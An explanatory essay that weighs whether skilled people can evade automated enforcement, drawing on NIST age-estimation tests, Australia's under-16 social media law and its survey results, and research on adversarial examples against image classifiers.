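# Can technically skilled people reliably evade automated surveillance and enforcement?

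## What the claim says, and how automated enforcement works

Automated enforcement uses software to find rule violations and respond to them with little or no human review. Banks use it to catch payment fraud, platforms to catch uploads of prohibited images, police to find wanted people in camera footage, road authorities to monitor passing cars, and some websites to keep out visitors who are too young. The operator is whoever runs such a system and wants it to find violations. An evader is someone who deliberately acts to keep the system from finding or stopping a violation.

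People often argue that automated surveillance and enforcement systems are brittle, and that anyone with enough motivation and technical knowledge can get round them. This argument is currently most open in the debate over age checks. In March 2026 a coalition of security and privacy researchers called for a moratorium on online age-check mandates, arguing that the systems are technically flawed and easily circumvented (MLex, *Researchers urge moratorium on online age checks; warn of censorship, surveillance risks*, 2026). The board of Informatics Europe, which represents academic computer science in Europe, has made the same complaint. AVPA (2026), the trade association of companies that sell age checks, answered that the researchers had judged the whole idea by its worst implementations. AVPA has a commercial interest in defending age checks, but the failure of one badly built system is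 still weak evidence about a well-built one.

"Easily circumvented" is also a broader claim than saying that technically skilled people can evade enforcement. If an ordinary teenager can get past a check, doing so takes little technical knowledge.

### The argument and its premises

The case for evasion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The detector, which is the component that turns an observation into a score for how likely a violation is, learns its patterns from past cases.
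2. A deliberate opponent can depart from those patterns and still commit the violation.
3. The opponent sees the system before acting, whereas the operator had to build it without seeing the opponent.

Conclusion: people with enough skill get through.

Premise 1 holds for much automated enforcement, but not all of it. Developers train age-estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing test of such software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A speed camera, however, measures a speed and has no learned pattern for a driver to depart from. The same is true of a website that checks with a bank whether a card number is valid. The argument therefore applies to fewer systems than the claim people usually draw from it.

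Premise 2 has the best support. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines evasion as changing an input to a trained model so that it stays similar to the original but the model makes the prediction the attacker wants. NIST adds that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their methods. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. But the premise also requires that the evader "still commit the violation". A fraudster who makes a payment look innocent by sending it to its rightful owner doesn't meet that condition, because no money is stolen.

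Premise 3 is true after the operator has fixed the design and before the evader acts. How much the evader can see varies widely between systems. The operator can also act again, by retraining the detector or re-examining old records.

Grant all three premises and the conclusion still leaves open how often skilled people get through, and how many of them do.

### Three meanings of "can be evaded"

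If a website estimates each visitor's age from a photograph, the claim that people can evade the check might mean that a skilled person succeeds once, that the same person succeeds every time, or that so many people succeed that the age rule loses its effect.

A single successful demonstration doesn't show that someone can keep evading a system. Suppose a method gets someone past a check nine times in ten, which would look impressive in a laboratory. If each outcome is independent, the chance of passing twenty checks in a row is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%.

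Independence is a strong assumption, and the NIST test provides evidence both for and against it. Hanaoka and colleagues ran 33 algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Estimates for consecutive days differed by roughly one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm. A person who passes one day because of this noise may fail the next. But the six algorithms in the original edition also overestimated Kalina's age in nearly every picture, often by about five years across the whole period. A 17-year-old whose age is overestimated that consistently might pass repeatedly without any skill.

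Whether evasion is common enough to make a rule ineffective depends on the whole population. Imagine 1,000 17-year-olds who try to enter, of whom 50 have a method that never fails. If the software wrongly admits 1.9% of the others (the lowest figure for 17-year-olds in NIST's August 2025 edition, for a common setting), about 68 of the 1,000 get in. The system has still stopped 93% of them, even though 50 people can reliably evade it. With the worst algorithm in the same edition, about 522 would get in even if none of them tried to evade the check, so a rule can fail without skilled evaders. To argue from a few successes to general failure, one would have to show that skilled people can pass their method to everyone else.

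Evidence about the overall effect of real age checks was thin when the two sides exchanged letters in March 2026. According to a summary in the trade publication Biometric Update, the scientists' position was that nobody yet knew what effect the checks would have. The publication also quoted supporters, who claimed that carefully designed checks can "materially reduce" minors' exposure to restricted material. Because this claim is only of a partial effect, a skilled teenager getting past the checks does not refute it.

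### The case for enforcement

Defenders of enforcement measure success differently, and their argument deserves the same treatment:

1. A rule exists to make violations rarer, and it can do so without stopping every one.
2. An evader who wants a lasting benefit has to keep succeeding, while the operator may need to succeed only once.
3. Each attempt costs effort, and each failure carries some risk of a penalty.

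Conclusion: a detector with plenty of holes can still make violation a bad bargain for most people.

Whether this works depends on the consequences of failure and on how often the evader has to pass. A person who moves stolen money through a bank has to get every transfer past the detector, and one failure may lead to a frozen account and a police file. But a minor who fails a photo-based age check usually faces nothing worse than a request for some other proof of age. Hanaoka and colleagues note that age estimation can run without storing the photograph, which protects privacy but means that a failed attempt may leave no trace. And if the site checks only when someone opens an account, the minor may need to succeed only once. So the defenders' second and third premises are true of some systems but not others, and both can be false even when the detector is good.

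### From rule to appeal

Most enforcement systems have six stages: a rule, an observation, a score, a threshold, an action and an appeal.

The rule here is that nobody under 18 may enter. Legislators often leave the method of checking age open. In the United Kingdom, the online safety and data protection regulators, Ofcom and the ICO, take what the legal blog Inside Privacy describes as a risk-based and "tech-neutral" approach to age checks. The rule depends on a person's date of birth, which a camera cannot detect, so any method the operator picks will rely on a substitute for it.

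The observation is a photograph, and its quality affects the result. The algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings, where heads turn and contrast is low, than on photographs from immigration offices. Visitors have more control over this stage than any other, since at home they hold the camera.

The detector then turns the photograph into a score, in this case an estimated age. A lower estimate means stronger suspicion. On immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 years for the worst.

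With errors of that size, an operator who stopped only people with an estimated age under 18 would admit many 17-year-olds. Operators usually set a "challenge age" above the legal one, commonly 25 for a legal limit of 18, and admit only people whose estimated age reaches it. The challenge age is the system's threshold. A threshold is generally the score above which a system acts, but this check acts on estimates below the challenge age, because a lower estimated age is more suspicious. Raising the challenge age therefore makes the check stricter.

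The action is mild, since the site only sends anyone below the challenge age to a second check, such as an identity document, a payment card or a comparison with a photograph from an earlier verified session. For a 22-year-old, this check also serves as the appeal. In a system that issues fines, the appeal comes after the penalty. In both systems, appeals correct only mistakes that count against the person, such as turning away an adult. A 17-year-old whom the site lets in has no reason to complain, so an operator who relies on complaints to find errors will learn almost nothing about the minors it admits.

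### Misses, false alarms, coverage and base rate

A miss is a violation that the system checked and that scored below the threshold. In the age check it is a 17-year-old whose estimated age comes out at 25 or more. A false alarm is an innocent case that scored above the threshold, which here means an adult whom the software takes for someone younger than 25. (Hanaoka and colleagues use the opposite labels. They count an admitted minor as a "false positive" and a challenged adult as a "false negative", since for them a positive result means that the person looks old enough.)

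At a challenge age of 25, the 33 algorithms missed between 1.9% and 52.2% of 17-year-olds. Younger children are easier to catch. One mid-ranked algorithm missed 10.3% of 17-year-olds but 2.0% of 14-year-olds. A miss rate for "minors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing their ages. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* puts the lowest rate at this setting at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, as of May 2026, but does not give the mix of ages behind it.

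All of these figures come from archived official photographs. NIST did not test disguises, cosmetics or any other deliberate deception, and it did not test the second check. The figures measure how often the software fails when nobody is trying to fool it. It presumably fails more often against an evader, but the test did not measure how much more.

The base rate is the share of all checked cases that are violations. One of the stronger algorithms misses 1.9% of 17-year-olds and raises a false alarm on 14.0% of adults (averaged evenly over ages 18 to 71). If it checks 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are 17 and the rest are adults, the base rate is 10%. It admits 19 of the minors and challenges the other 981, along with 1,260 adults. If the base rate falls to 1%, with 100 minors among the 10,000, the same algorithm challenges 98 minors and 1,386 adults, or about fourteen adults for every minor.

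Coverage is the share of violations that the system checks at all. Suppose that for every 17-year-old who faces the check, another reaches the same material through a site that has none. Coverage is then 50%. If the second check stops everyone who is sent to it and should not pass, the share of violations that the operator prevents is:

coverage × (1 − miss rate) = 0.50 × 0.981 ≈ 49%

A perfect detector would raise that to 50%. No detector ever scored the teenagers on the other site, so even the most careful test of the detector will not count them as misses. Evaders can either fool the detector or go where nobody is checking, and the second takes much less technical skill.

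### What an evader may know

Researchers classify attacks on learned models by how much the attacker knows. SC Media's account of an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy lists white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system; black-box attacks, which assume little or none; and gray-box attacks, which fall in between. For enforcement, it helps to divide black-box attacks further by what the model returns. NIST notes that a person who can submit inputs to a model may receive only its decisions, or its confidence as well.

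| What the evader has | What that means in the age check | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| The design | A full copy of the age-estimation software | White-box |
| The scores | The site displays the estimated age after each photograph | Black-box, with scores |
| Only the decisions | The site displays "enter" or "show a document" | Black-box, decisions only |
| Nothing | The visitor does not know that a check is running, or never learns the result | No settled term |

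What an evader can see differs greatly from one row to the next. For example, someone who sees scores can tell an estimate of 19 from an estimate of 24, but someone who sees only decisions cannot, because both estimates lead to the same request for a document. This matters most for an adaptive evader, meaning one who changes method in response to how the particular system works or reacts. Premise 3 of the case for evasion, that the opponent sees the system before acting, is plainly true in the top row and false in the bottom one. Many public websites probably fall somewhere between.

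Evasion also requires the ability to alter what a deployed model receives, which NIST lists as a capability separate from knowledge of the model. A person sitting in front of a clerk's camera, under the clerk's lights, has far less control over the image than a person at home with a phone, even if both have read the same source code.

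## Acts the system never checks

Coverage limits what even a perfect detector can achieve, and it is the first of three factors in the chance that a violation leads to a sanction:

chance of a sanction = coverage × detection rate × rate of action

The detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate. The rate of action is the share of detected violations that the operator does something about, for example by closing an account or issuing a fine. If a system checks half of all violations, detects 95% of those and acts on 80% of its detections, the result is:

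0.50 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.38

So 38% of violations lead to a sanction. Improving the detection rate from the 95% a vendor might quote to 100% would raise that share to only 40%. Acting on every detection would instead raise it to 47.5%, and checking every violation would raise it to 76%.

The 38% is also an average, so it may not match any one person's risk. A violation in the checked half has a 76% chance of a sanction, and one in the unchecked half has none. Anyone who knows which half is unchecked can keep their violations there and avoid sanctions.

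An operator cannot measure its coverage from its own records, so someone else has to count the violations. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has tried to do this for the country's new social media age limit by surveying children.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. In eSafety's view, the law covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law applies only to accounts, so it does not cover a child who watches YouTube without logging in. Children and parents face no penalties (eSafety, *Early days, early insights*, 2026).

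Enforcement happens at two levels. Each platform looks for accounts held by children and removes them, while the regulator looks for platforms that are not trying hard enough and fines them. This splits the operator's role between the regulator, which wants violations found, and the platforms, which run the software and lose a user each time a check works.

A platform cannot satisfy the law just by accepting the age a user types in. eSafety's March 2026 compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age*, says platforms should apply a series of checks and move suspected children on to a more robust check, such as one through a bank or an identity document. But a platform does not break the law merely because some children still have accounts. The regulator has to prove that the platform lacked appropriate systems and processes, as eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*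 explains.

### What happened to the accounts

eSafety designed its evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025, before the law took effect, it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, along with one parent of each. In March and April 2026 it went back to 1,021 of the children and their parents. The published results cover the 803 children who were still under 16 at that point, and compare each child's answers before and after.

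Among those 803, the share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. This drop of 10.3 percentage points is about a fifth of the starting level, which is the basis for the 20 percent decrease that eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant cited in August (MLex (2026)). About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one three months later. Another 5% of the sample had gained an account by then.

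Use fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Of the sample, 13% lost or gave up their last account, but most of them (10% of the sample) kept using at least one of the platforms without an account of their own. The share of all children who used the platforms this way rose from roughly 34% to 39%. Some were presumably watching videos without logging in, and others were using a parent's or friend's account. Headlines saying that over 80% of under-16s are still on social media are therefore accurate, but that figure counts use, which the law does not forbid.

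The same caution applies to a study that the British Medical Journal published in June 2026. It found that 85% of a group of Australians aged 12 to 17 continued to use restricted platforms, according to the Associated Press report in Mint, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*. That is close to eSafety's 81.5%, but the group includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who may lawfully have accounts.

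A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the law's effect. The children were a few months older by the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so ageing may have hidden part of the effect.

An earlier eSafety survey suggests a bigger change. In January and February 2026 the regulator asked 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, and the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% after it. The two studies cover different ages, but parents may also know less than they did. Among parents of children who had recently used social media, the share unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% between the two waves of the main evaluation, so the children's own answers are probably the better guide.

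### Five million accounts

Platforms reported removing or blocking about 4.7 million Australian accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 310,000 others by the start of March 2026, a total of just over five million. Yet Australia has only 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, according to a briefing in eSafety's *Log 193 Document Set* (2026), a collection of internal papers released under freedom of information law.

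Many children have several accounts, some of which had been unused, so four in ten children still have an account even though platforms removed two for every child. eSafety wanted the unused accounts closed too, because a child who lost one account could otherwise have switched to another. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it removed more than 750,000 accounts by 30 June 2026, over 500,000 of them before the law took effect.

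These totals show that the platforms did a good deal of work, but not what share of the violations they dealt with, because nobody knows how many accounts under-16s had before the removals. The totals also include any adults' accounts that platforms removed after mistaking their owners for children, although eSafety saw no sign that this was widespread.

In the survey, 34.7% of the 451 children who had an account before the law and had recently used it said that a platform had shut down at least one of their accounts because of the law. This is a more useful measure, and it is roughly the product of the three factors in the formula, counted per child instead of per account. Some of these children kept other accounts or opened new ones, so the share who lost access was lower.

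Some children left for reasons other than enforcement. In the parents' survey, 43.6% of those whose child had lost at least one account said the platform had deactivated it, 36.3% said the child had and 26.6% said a parent had (they could give more than one answer). The formula leaves out people who comply without being caught, and Inman Grant puts much of her hope in them. She has compared the law to speed limits, which are not a failure just because some people speed. The government likewise defended the law in the High Court in November 2026 as a harm minimisation measure, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026). This is a fair standard, and some evidence suggests that norms are changing. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. However, an Australian 14-year-old who breaks the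 rule risks only losing the account, not the fine that a speeding driver faces.

### Why children still had accounts

eSafety asked the children who still had an account at three months to explain why. There were 357 of them, and they could choose several answers. The last column of the table matches each answer to the part of the formula that seems to have failed.

| Reason the child gave | Share of the 357 | What seems to have failed |
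|---|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% | Coverage, or detection |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | Coverage, or detection |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% | Detection |
| The child got round the check in some other way, such as with another person's ID | 12.0% | Detection |
| A parent helped the child get round the restriction | 10.9% | Usually detection |
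| The platform closed the account and the child opened another | 8.5% | Action, then coverage or detection |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% | Coverage |
| A parent reported the account and the platform left it open | 4.1% | Action |
| The child appealed and got the account back | 2.5% | Appeal |

A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a connection appear to come from another country. If a child in Australia uses one, a platform may take the child for a foreign visitor and never start the Australian age check.

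Some of the first row may reflect failures of detection rather than coverage. Meta, for instance, runs software that looks for clues to age in people's profiles, such as birthday posts or mentions of a school grade. If this software wrongly concludes that a 14-year-old is old enough, the child never receives a request for proof of age and would give the same survey answer as a child whose account was never examined. Still, the March compliance update suggests that gaps in coverage were common. Some platforms did not use this kind of software to enforce the age limit, and most did not run an independent age check at or near sign-up.

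The second row doesn't necessarily describe evasion of this law either. Some children may have entered a false age years ago to get past an earlier, lower age limit. eSafety gives the example of a girl who signed up at 12 claiming to be 14, so two years later the platform treats her as 16. A false age like this still works only where the platform does little further checking.

The third row fits the errors that Hanaoka and colleagues measured near age 18. Software that estimates age from a face is also less accurate near 16. Even so, at least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. eSafety remarks that many children would obviously try it.

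Some platforms also allowed more than ten attempts, although the recommended maximum is five. Allowing repeated attempts can turn a tolerable detector into a poor one without any change to the model. If a check wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt were independent, five attempts would get that child through about 67% of the time.

These percentages cover only children who still had an account, not those whom the platforms had removed, so the 50.2% is not the share of all under-16 accounts that nobody checked. Of all the children sampled, about 21% had an account and said that a platform had not asked their age, about 8% had one and said that a check had misjudged them, and about 3% had one and said that they had used a VPN. The VPN and "some other way" answers together cover at most about 8% of the sample. The answers are also self-reported, and a child may not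 know why an account survived or may not want to admit to a trick.

### Fines for the platforms

Enforcement against the platforms has been slow for a different reason. Within four months, by March 2026, the regulator had named five platforms it was investigating: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The delay since then has been in acting against them. eSafety said in July that to win a penalty in court, it must analyse which steps each platform could have taken, what they would have cost, how well they would have worked and which ones the platform took.

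Parliament responded with a law, given assent on 11 September 2026, that widened eSafety's powers to gather evidence and doubled the maximum fine for platforms. Reports differ on the new maximum. Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* puts it at A$99 million, twice the A$49.5 million that eSafety had been quoting. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* puts it at A$109.2 million, twice the earlier figure in Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*.

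Both sums are small for the largest companies. In November the government secured support for a separate bill on harmful content and addictive features. It sets fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, and some platforms have revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year (Boursorama's *Les géants de la tech pourraient se voir infliger des amendes*).

On 19 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected court action against all five platforms and that the commissioner was preparing her case. The High Court heard two constitutional challenges to the law on 3 and 4 November, and its ruling will probably take months, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026).

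### Movement to other services

Enforcement can reduce its own coverage by driving people elsewhere. In the worked example above, the system checks 500 of every 1,000 violations and sanctions 380. If 100 of those 500 move to a service that nobody checks, sanctions fall to 304. The detection rate is still 95% and the rate of action is still 80%, so an operator who watches only those two figures would miss the drop.

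In Australia, downloads of several smaller alternative apps jumped around 10 December 2025, then dropped within weeks. Australians downloaded Bluesky, a small rival to X, 1,571 times in the first week of December and 136 times in the last two weeks. Pinterest and Roblox, however, grew over the month as a whole. eSafety acknowledges in an internal briefing that download figures don't show a person's age or whether anyone went on to use the app.

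Between the two waves of the children's survey, the share of children who had used Pinterest in the previous four weeks rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share who had used BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Neither service was on eSafety's list. Reddit was on the list, but its share also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, so not all of the movement was away from regulated services. eSafety says it cannot tell whether these changes are a response to the law or ordinary shifts in fashion.

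Coverage can also extend to the services children move to. Bluesky and Lemon8, a lifestyle app, told the regulator, eSafety, that they considered themselves covered by the law. eSafety accepts that it can't list every service that meets the definition, and concentrates on the platforms with the most Australian users. Many small services therefore get little attention, but so far few children seem to have moved to them. At three months, for example, 1.9% of the sample had recently used Lemon8.

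The larger change was in messaging, with the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rising from 40.5% to 52.3%. The share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Standalone messaging apps and online games are exempt from the age limit. Children did not report using social media any less often over the same period, so across the sample the extra messaging seems to have added to social media use rather than replaced it.

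A child who swaps Instagram for a messaging app has complied with the law, so whether the switch counts as a failure depends on the law's purpose. In court, the government's lawyers blamed the platforms' design features for harms such as addictive use and poor sleep. If they are right, switching to plain messaging could be an improvement. It would do less for a child bullied by classmates, who can send messages too. In January and February 2026, eSafety saw no notable change from a year earlier in complaints of cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts.

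### Would skilled children have got through anyway?

About seven in ten Australian children with accounts kept at least one, but most of the reasons they gave involve no technical skill, so the figure does not prove that people can get round automated enforcement. Half of those who still had an account said that a platform had not asked their age, and the next most common answer was that the account listed a false age. Wells told the National Press Club in October that "the law is not failing" and that the platforms are failing to comply with it. She has an interest in saying so, but the survey results for the first three months mostly support her.

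eSafety suggests that children made little use of workarounds because they had little need of them. A 13-year-old whose account still works has no reason to try anything harder. The low figure for VPNs, 7.4%, therefore doesn't show that skilled evasion is rare or difficult. If the platforms begin to check everyone, that figure might rise sharply or barely move, and the present data aren't enough to predict which.

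Some platforms that did not trust their software to identify children logged out every Australian user and required an independent age check before letting anyone back in. These checks should have covered nearly all existing accounts on those platforms, so the share of under-16s who got back in, and how they did it, would be much better evidence about skill than the national averages are. But eSafety is withholding figures for individual companies while its investigations continue.

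eSafety scheduled its six-month survey for June and July 2026, before Parliament doubled the fines, and its twelve-month survey for November and December. On 9 November, Meta announced that it had begun using age ranges that parents give Apple and Apple passes on when a teenager downloads an app. If such checks become common, the twelve-month survey could be the first to include children who have to make an effort to keep their accounts.

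## Why small changes can defeat a learned detector

If platforms do start to check every account, a child who wants to keep one will need the detector to make a mistake. People who think a skilled evader can always cause one rely on arithmetic about detectors that add up many small signals, and on theorems about spaces with many dimensions. Both arguments depend on assumptions, and the theorems explain less about real images than their conclusions suggest.

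### The decision boundary

A detector receives each case as a list of numbers, called features. For a photograph, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. For a social media profile, one feature might be the number of posts that mention a school grade. If each feature is a coordinate, every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The threshold splits this space into inputs that trigger action and inputs that pass, and the surface between them is called the decision boundary.

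Developers set the boundary by adjusting the detector until it labels the training examples correctly. This fixes the boundary fairly well where there were plenty of examples. But the detector also scores every other point, including countless ones unlike any photograph ever taken, and training constrains the boundary much less there.

Training also doesn't distinguish the features that make something a violation from those that merely tend to accompany it. Birthday posts help Meta's software guess a user's age, but deleting them doesn't change a 14-year-old's age. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded that even image classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

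An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a learned model misjudges it. A person may see no difference. In one demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record was enough to change the label that Google's image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

### Ten thousand small changes

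The simplest kind of learned detector is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A linear detector might have 10,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02. An evader who knows the sign of every weight can shift each feature by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 10.

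Now let noise shift each feature by 0.05 in a random direction. Each contribution is still 0.001 in size, but about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. They rarely cancel exactly. For independent contributions, the average of the squared total is the sum of the squared contributions, which is 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01. The typical total is the square root of that, or 0.1. With n features, an average weight of size m and a shift of size ε, the two cases compare like this:

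- deliberate change: n × m × ε = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10
- random change: √n × m × ε = 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1

The second line assumes that the weights are all the same size, as they are here. The deliberate change is larger by a factor of n/√n = √n, which is 100 in this example. With 40,000 features the factor would be 200, even though no single change would be larger or easier to see.

If a typical violation scores 3 above the threshold, random noise of 0.05 per feature will almost never push it below, since 3 is thirty times the noise's typical effect on the score. An evader can push it below with a shift of 0.015 per feature, less than a third the size of the noise. A detector may therefore work for years on blurred and badly lit photographs and still fail on a deliberate alteration that is fainter than the blur.

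Experiments on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, fit this explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to distinguish 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% when they altered the images in ways that left the digits legible. They also trained neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, on digits with random noise added. Those networks misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

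The calculation does not apply directly to neural networks, because they are not linear as a whole. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the small changes to add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputed this. The networks it examined compute an exact weighted sum within each of many small regions of the input space and switch to a different sum in the next region. If the linear account were right, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they do not, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear account is therefore at best incomplete for neural networks. The arithmetic is still exact for linear detectors, and the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it works on networks, whatever the full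 reason.

The evader in the calculation also has two advantages that few real evaders have. One is knowing every weight in the model, which corresponds to having the system's full design. An evader without that knowledge can partly make up for it, because an alteration that fools one model often fools another with a different design. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made with a second network. Some evaders can also learn from a system's responses.

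The other advantage is control over every feature. A fraudster may choose the amount and timing of a payment but can't rewrite the victim's account history. If the evader controls only 100 of the 10,000 features, shifting each by 0.05 moves the score by 0.1, no more than random noise across all 10,000 would. Moving the score by 10 would require shifting each of those 100 features by 5, and changes that large may well defeat the purpose of the payment.

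### The geometric argument

By 2018 researchers had proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, and others had quickly broken most of them. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked whether any detector could avoid the problem. Their proof uses only the fact that a detector divides a space into regions, so it doesn't depend on how the detector works or learns.

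The simplest version assumes that all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere with radius 1. If a region covers at least half of the surface and we add every point within a short distance ε of it, the enlarged region is at least as large as a half-sphere enlarged by the same distance. This is a classical result called the isoperimetric inequality. In a space with many dimensions, the band added to the half-sphere covers almost all of the other half, though on an ordinary globe it would cover little of it.

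On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. A point's height above the equator is one of those coordinates. With 10,000 dimensions, a typical point therefore lies about 0.01 from the equator, and the same is true of an equator drawn in any other direction. Nearly every point on such a sphere is close to a boundary that cuts it in half.

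The theorem makes three assumptions. The detector gives every point a label. The label for the category in question, say "violation", covers no more than half of the sphere. And the cases in that category do not crowd too densely into one place. Let V be the highest density that they reach anywhere, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. If someone picks a case from the category at random, then the chance that the detector already gets it wrong, or that a point with a different label lies within distance ε, is at least:

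1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

The last factor shrinks extremely fast as n grows, but a larger V offsets this. The table gives the guarantee for ε = 0.1, which is about 3% of the distance to the opposite side of the sphere. V = 2 describes a category spread evenly over half of the sphere, and V = 10,000 describes one that is far more concentrated in at least one place.

| Number of features | Guaranteed share when V = 2 | Guaranteed share when V = 10,000 |
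|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | None |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | None |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

"None" means the formula gives a value below zero, so it provides no guarantee. If V stayed fixed, adding enough features would produce one. But V can also grow exponentially with the number of features, in which case adding more may never produce a guarantee.

Real images lie inside a cube rather than on a sphere, because each pixel value runs from 0 to 1 and adds one dimension. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube when changes are measured by straight-line distance. The result is much weaker when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as it does in most experiments. For a commonly used limit of 8/255 of the brightness range, their basic formula gives a lower bound below zero whatever the data, so it guarantees nothing. Their sharper version helps only if a category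 covers a very small part of the cube. The theorems therefore do not establish that the kind of adversarial example researchers study most is unavoidable.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an evader can make a violation pass as innocent. If an operator lets through only inputs that closely resemble known innocent ones, the "violation" label covers most of the space of possible inputs. The theorem as stated then guarantees only that small changes can get innocent inputs flagged, which doesn't help an evader. (Related theorems apply to smaller regions, as long as they are not vanishingly small.) Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could avoid the result by answering "don't know" over much of the space, but that an attacker could still spoil its performance by pushing images into that category. In an age check, however, "don't know" leads to a request for a document, so a 17-year-old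 who produced that answer would gain nothing.

The theorem guarantees only that a nearby point has a different label. The altered input may no longer be a violation, in which case the new label is correct. The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone can find the point, which may take more computation than an evader has available.

### How real data compare

Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging the MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. An image twice as wide and twice as tall then had four times as many features but no new information. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in exact proportion to the image, so enlargement gives an evader no basic advantage. Ordinary classifiers still became much easier to fool on the larger images, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

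They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs. The two have the same number of categories and almost the same number of features (3,136 and 3,072), but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without defensive training. This is probably because photographs within a category vary more and so spread over more of the space, which keeps V lower. Resolution alone is therefore a poor guide to how weak a detector is. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a small change.

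Any imperfect detector gets some set of inputs wrong, and on a high-dimensional sphere almost every point lies close to that set unless it is tiny. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly whether real images behave the same way, by searching for the set of errors that would leave a detector least vulnerable to small changes. On CIFAR-10, the search found a set containing 14.2% of the images, with only 29.2% of all images either inside it or within 8/255 per pixel of it. A detector that made its errors there would get 29.2% wrong under attack. The best-known defended model of the time had a similar ordinary error rate, 12.7%, but got 53.0% wrong under attack.

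The geometry of the data could therefore explain at most a little over half of that model's failures. On MNIST the estimate was 8.3% and the defended model's actual figure was 10.7%, so that model was already close to the limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that they found a set of errors, not a working detector, and that training a detector to match it might be very hard or even impossible. Still, a theorem about all detectors can't explain one detector's failures when a much better one might exist.

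*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* turns the question round and asks what the data must look like if a robust detector does exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, scale all inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose a detector gives the right answer for all but a share δ of cases, even after any change up to distance ε. They prove that at least one category must then have all but a share δ of its cases inside a region whose volume is no more than:

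C × e^(−nε)

Here C is the volume of the whole region that the detector labels as that category. With 3,072 features and ε = 0.1, the second factor is about 10⁻¹³³, so the cases have to occupy an extremely small part of the space. Natural images may well meet this condition, because most arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs of frogs are a tiny fraction of the rest.

Crowding is necessary for robustness but doesn't ensure it, since two categories might crowd into the same place. Pal and colleagues show that a robust detector exists if the categories occupy small, well-separated regions. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier theorem. In one of their examples, a category clusters so tightly around a single point on the sphere that V is infinite. The theorem's formula then gives no guarantee, and a straight cut through the sphere makes a robust detector.

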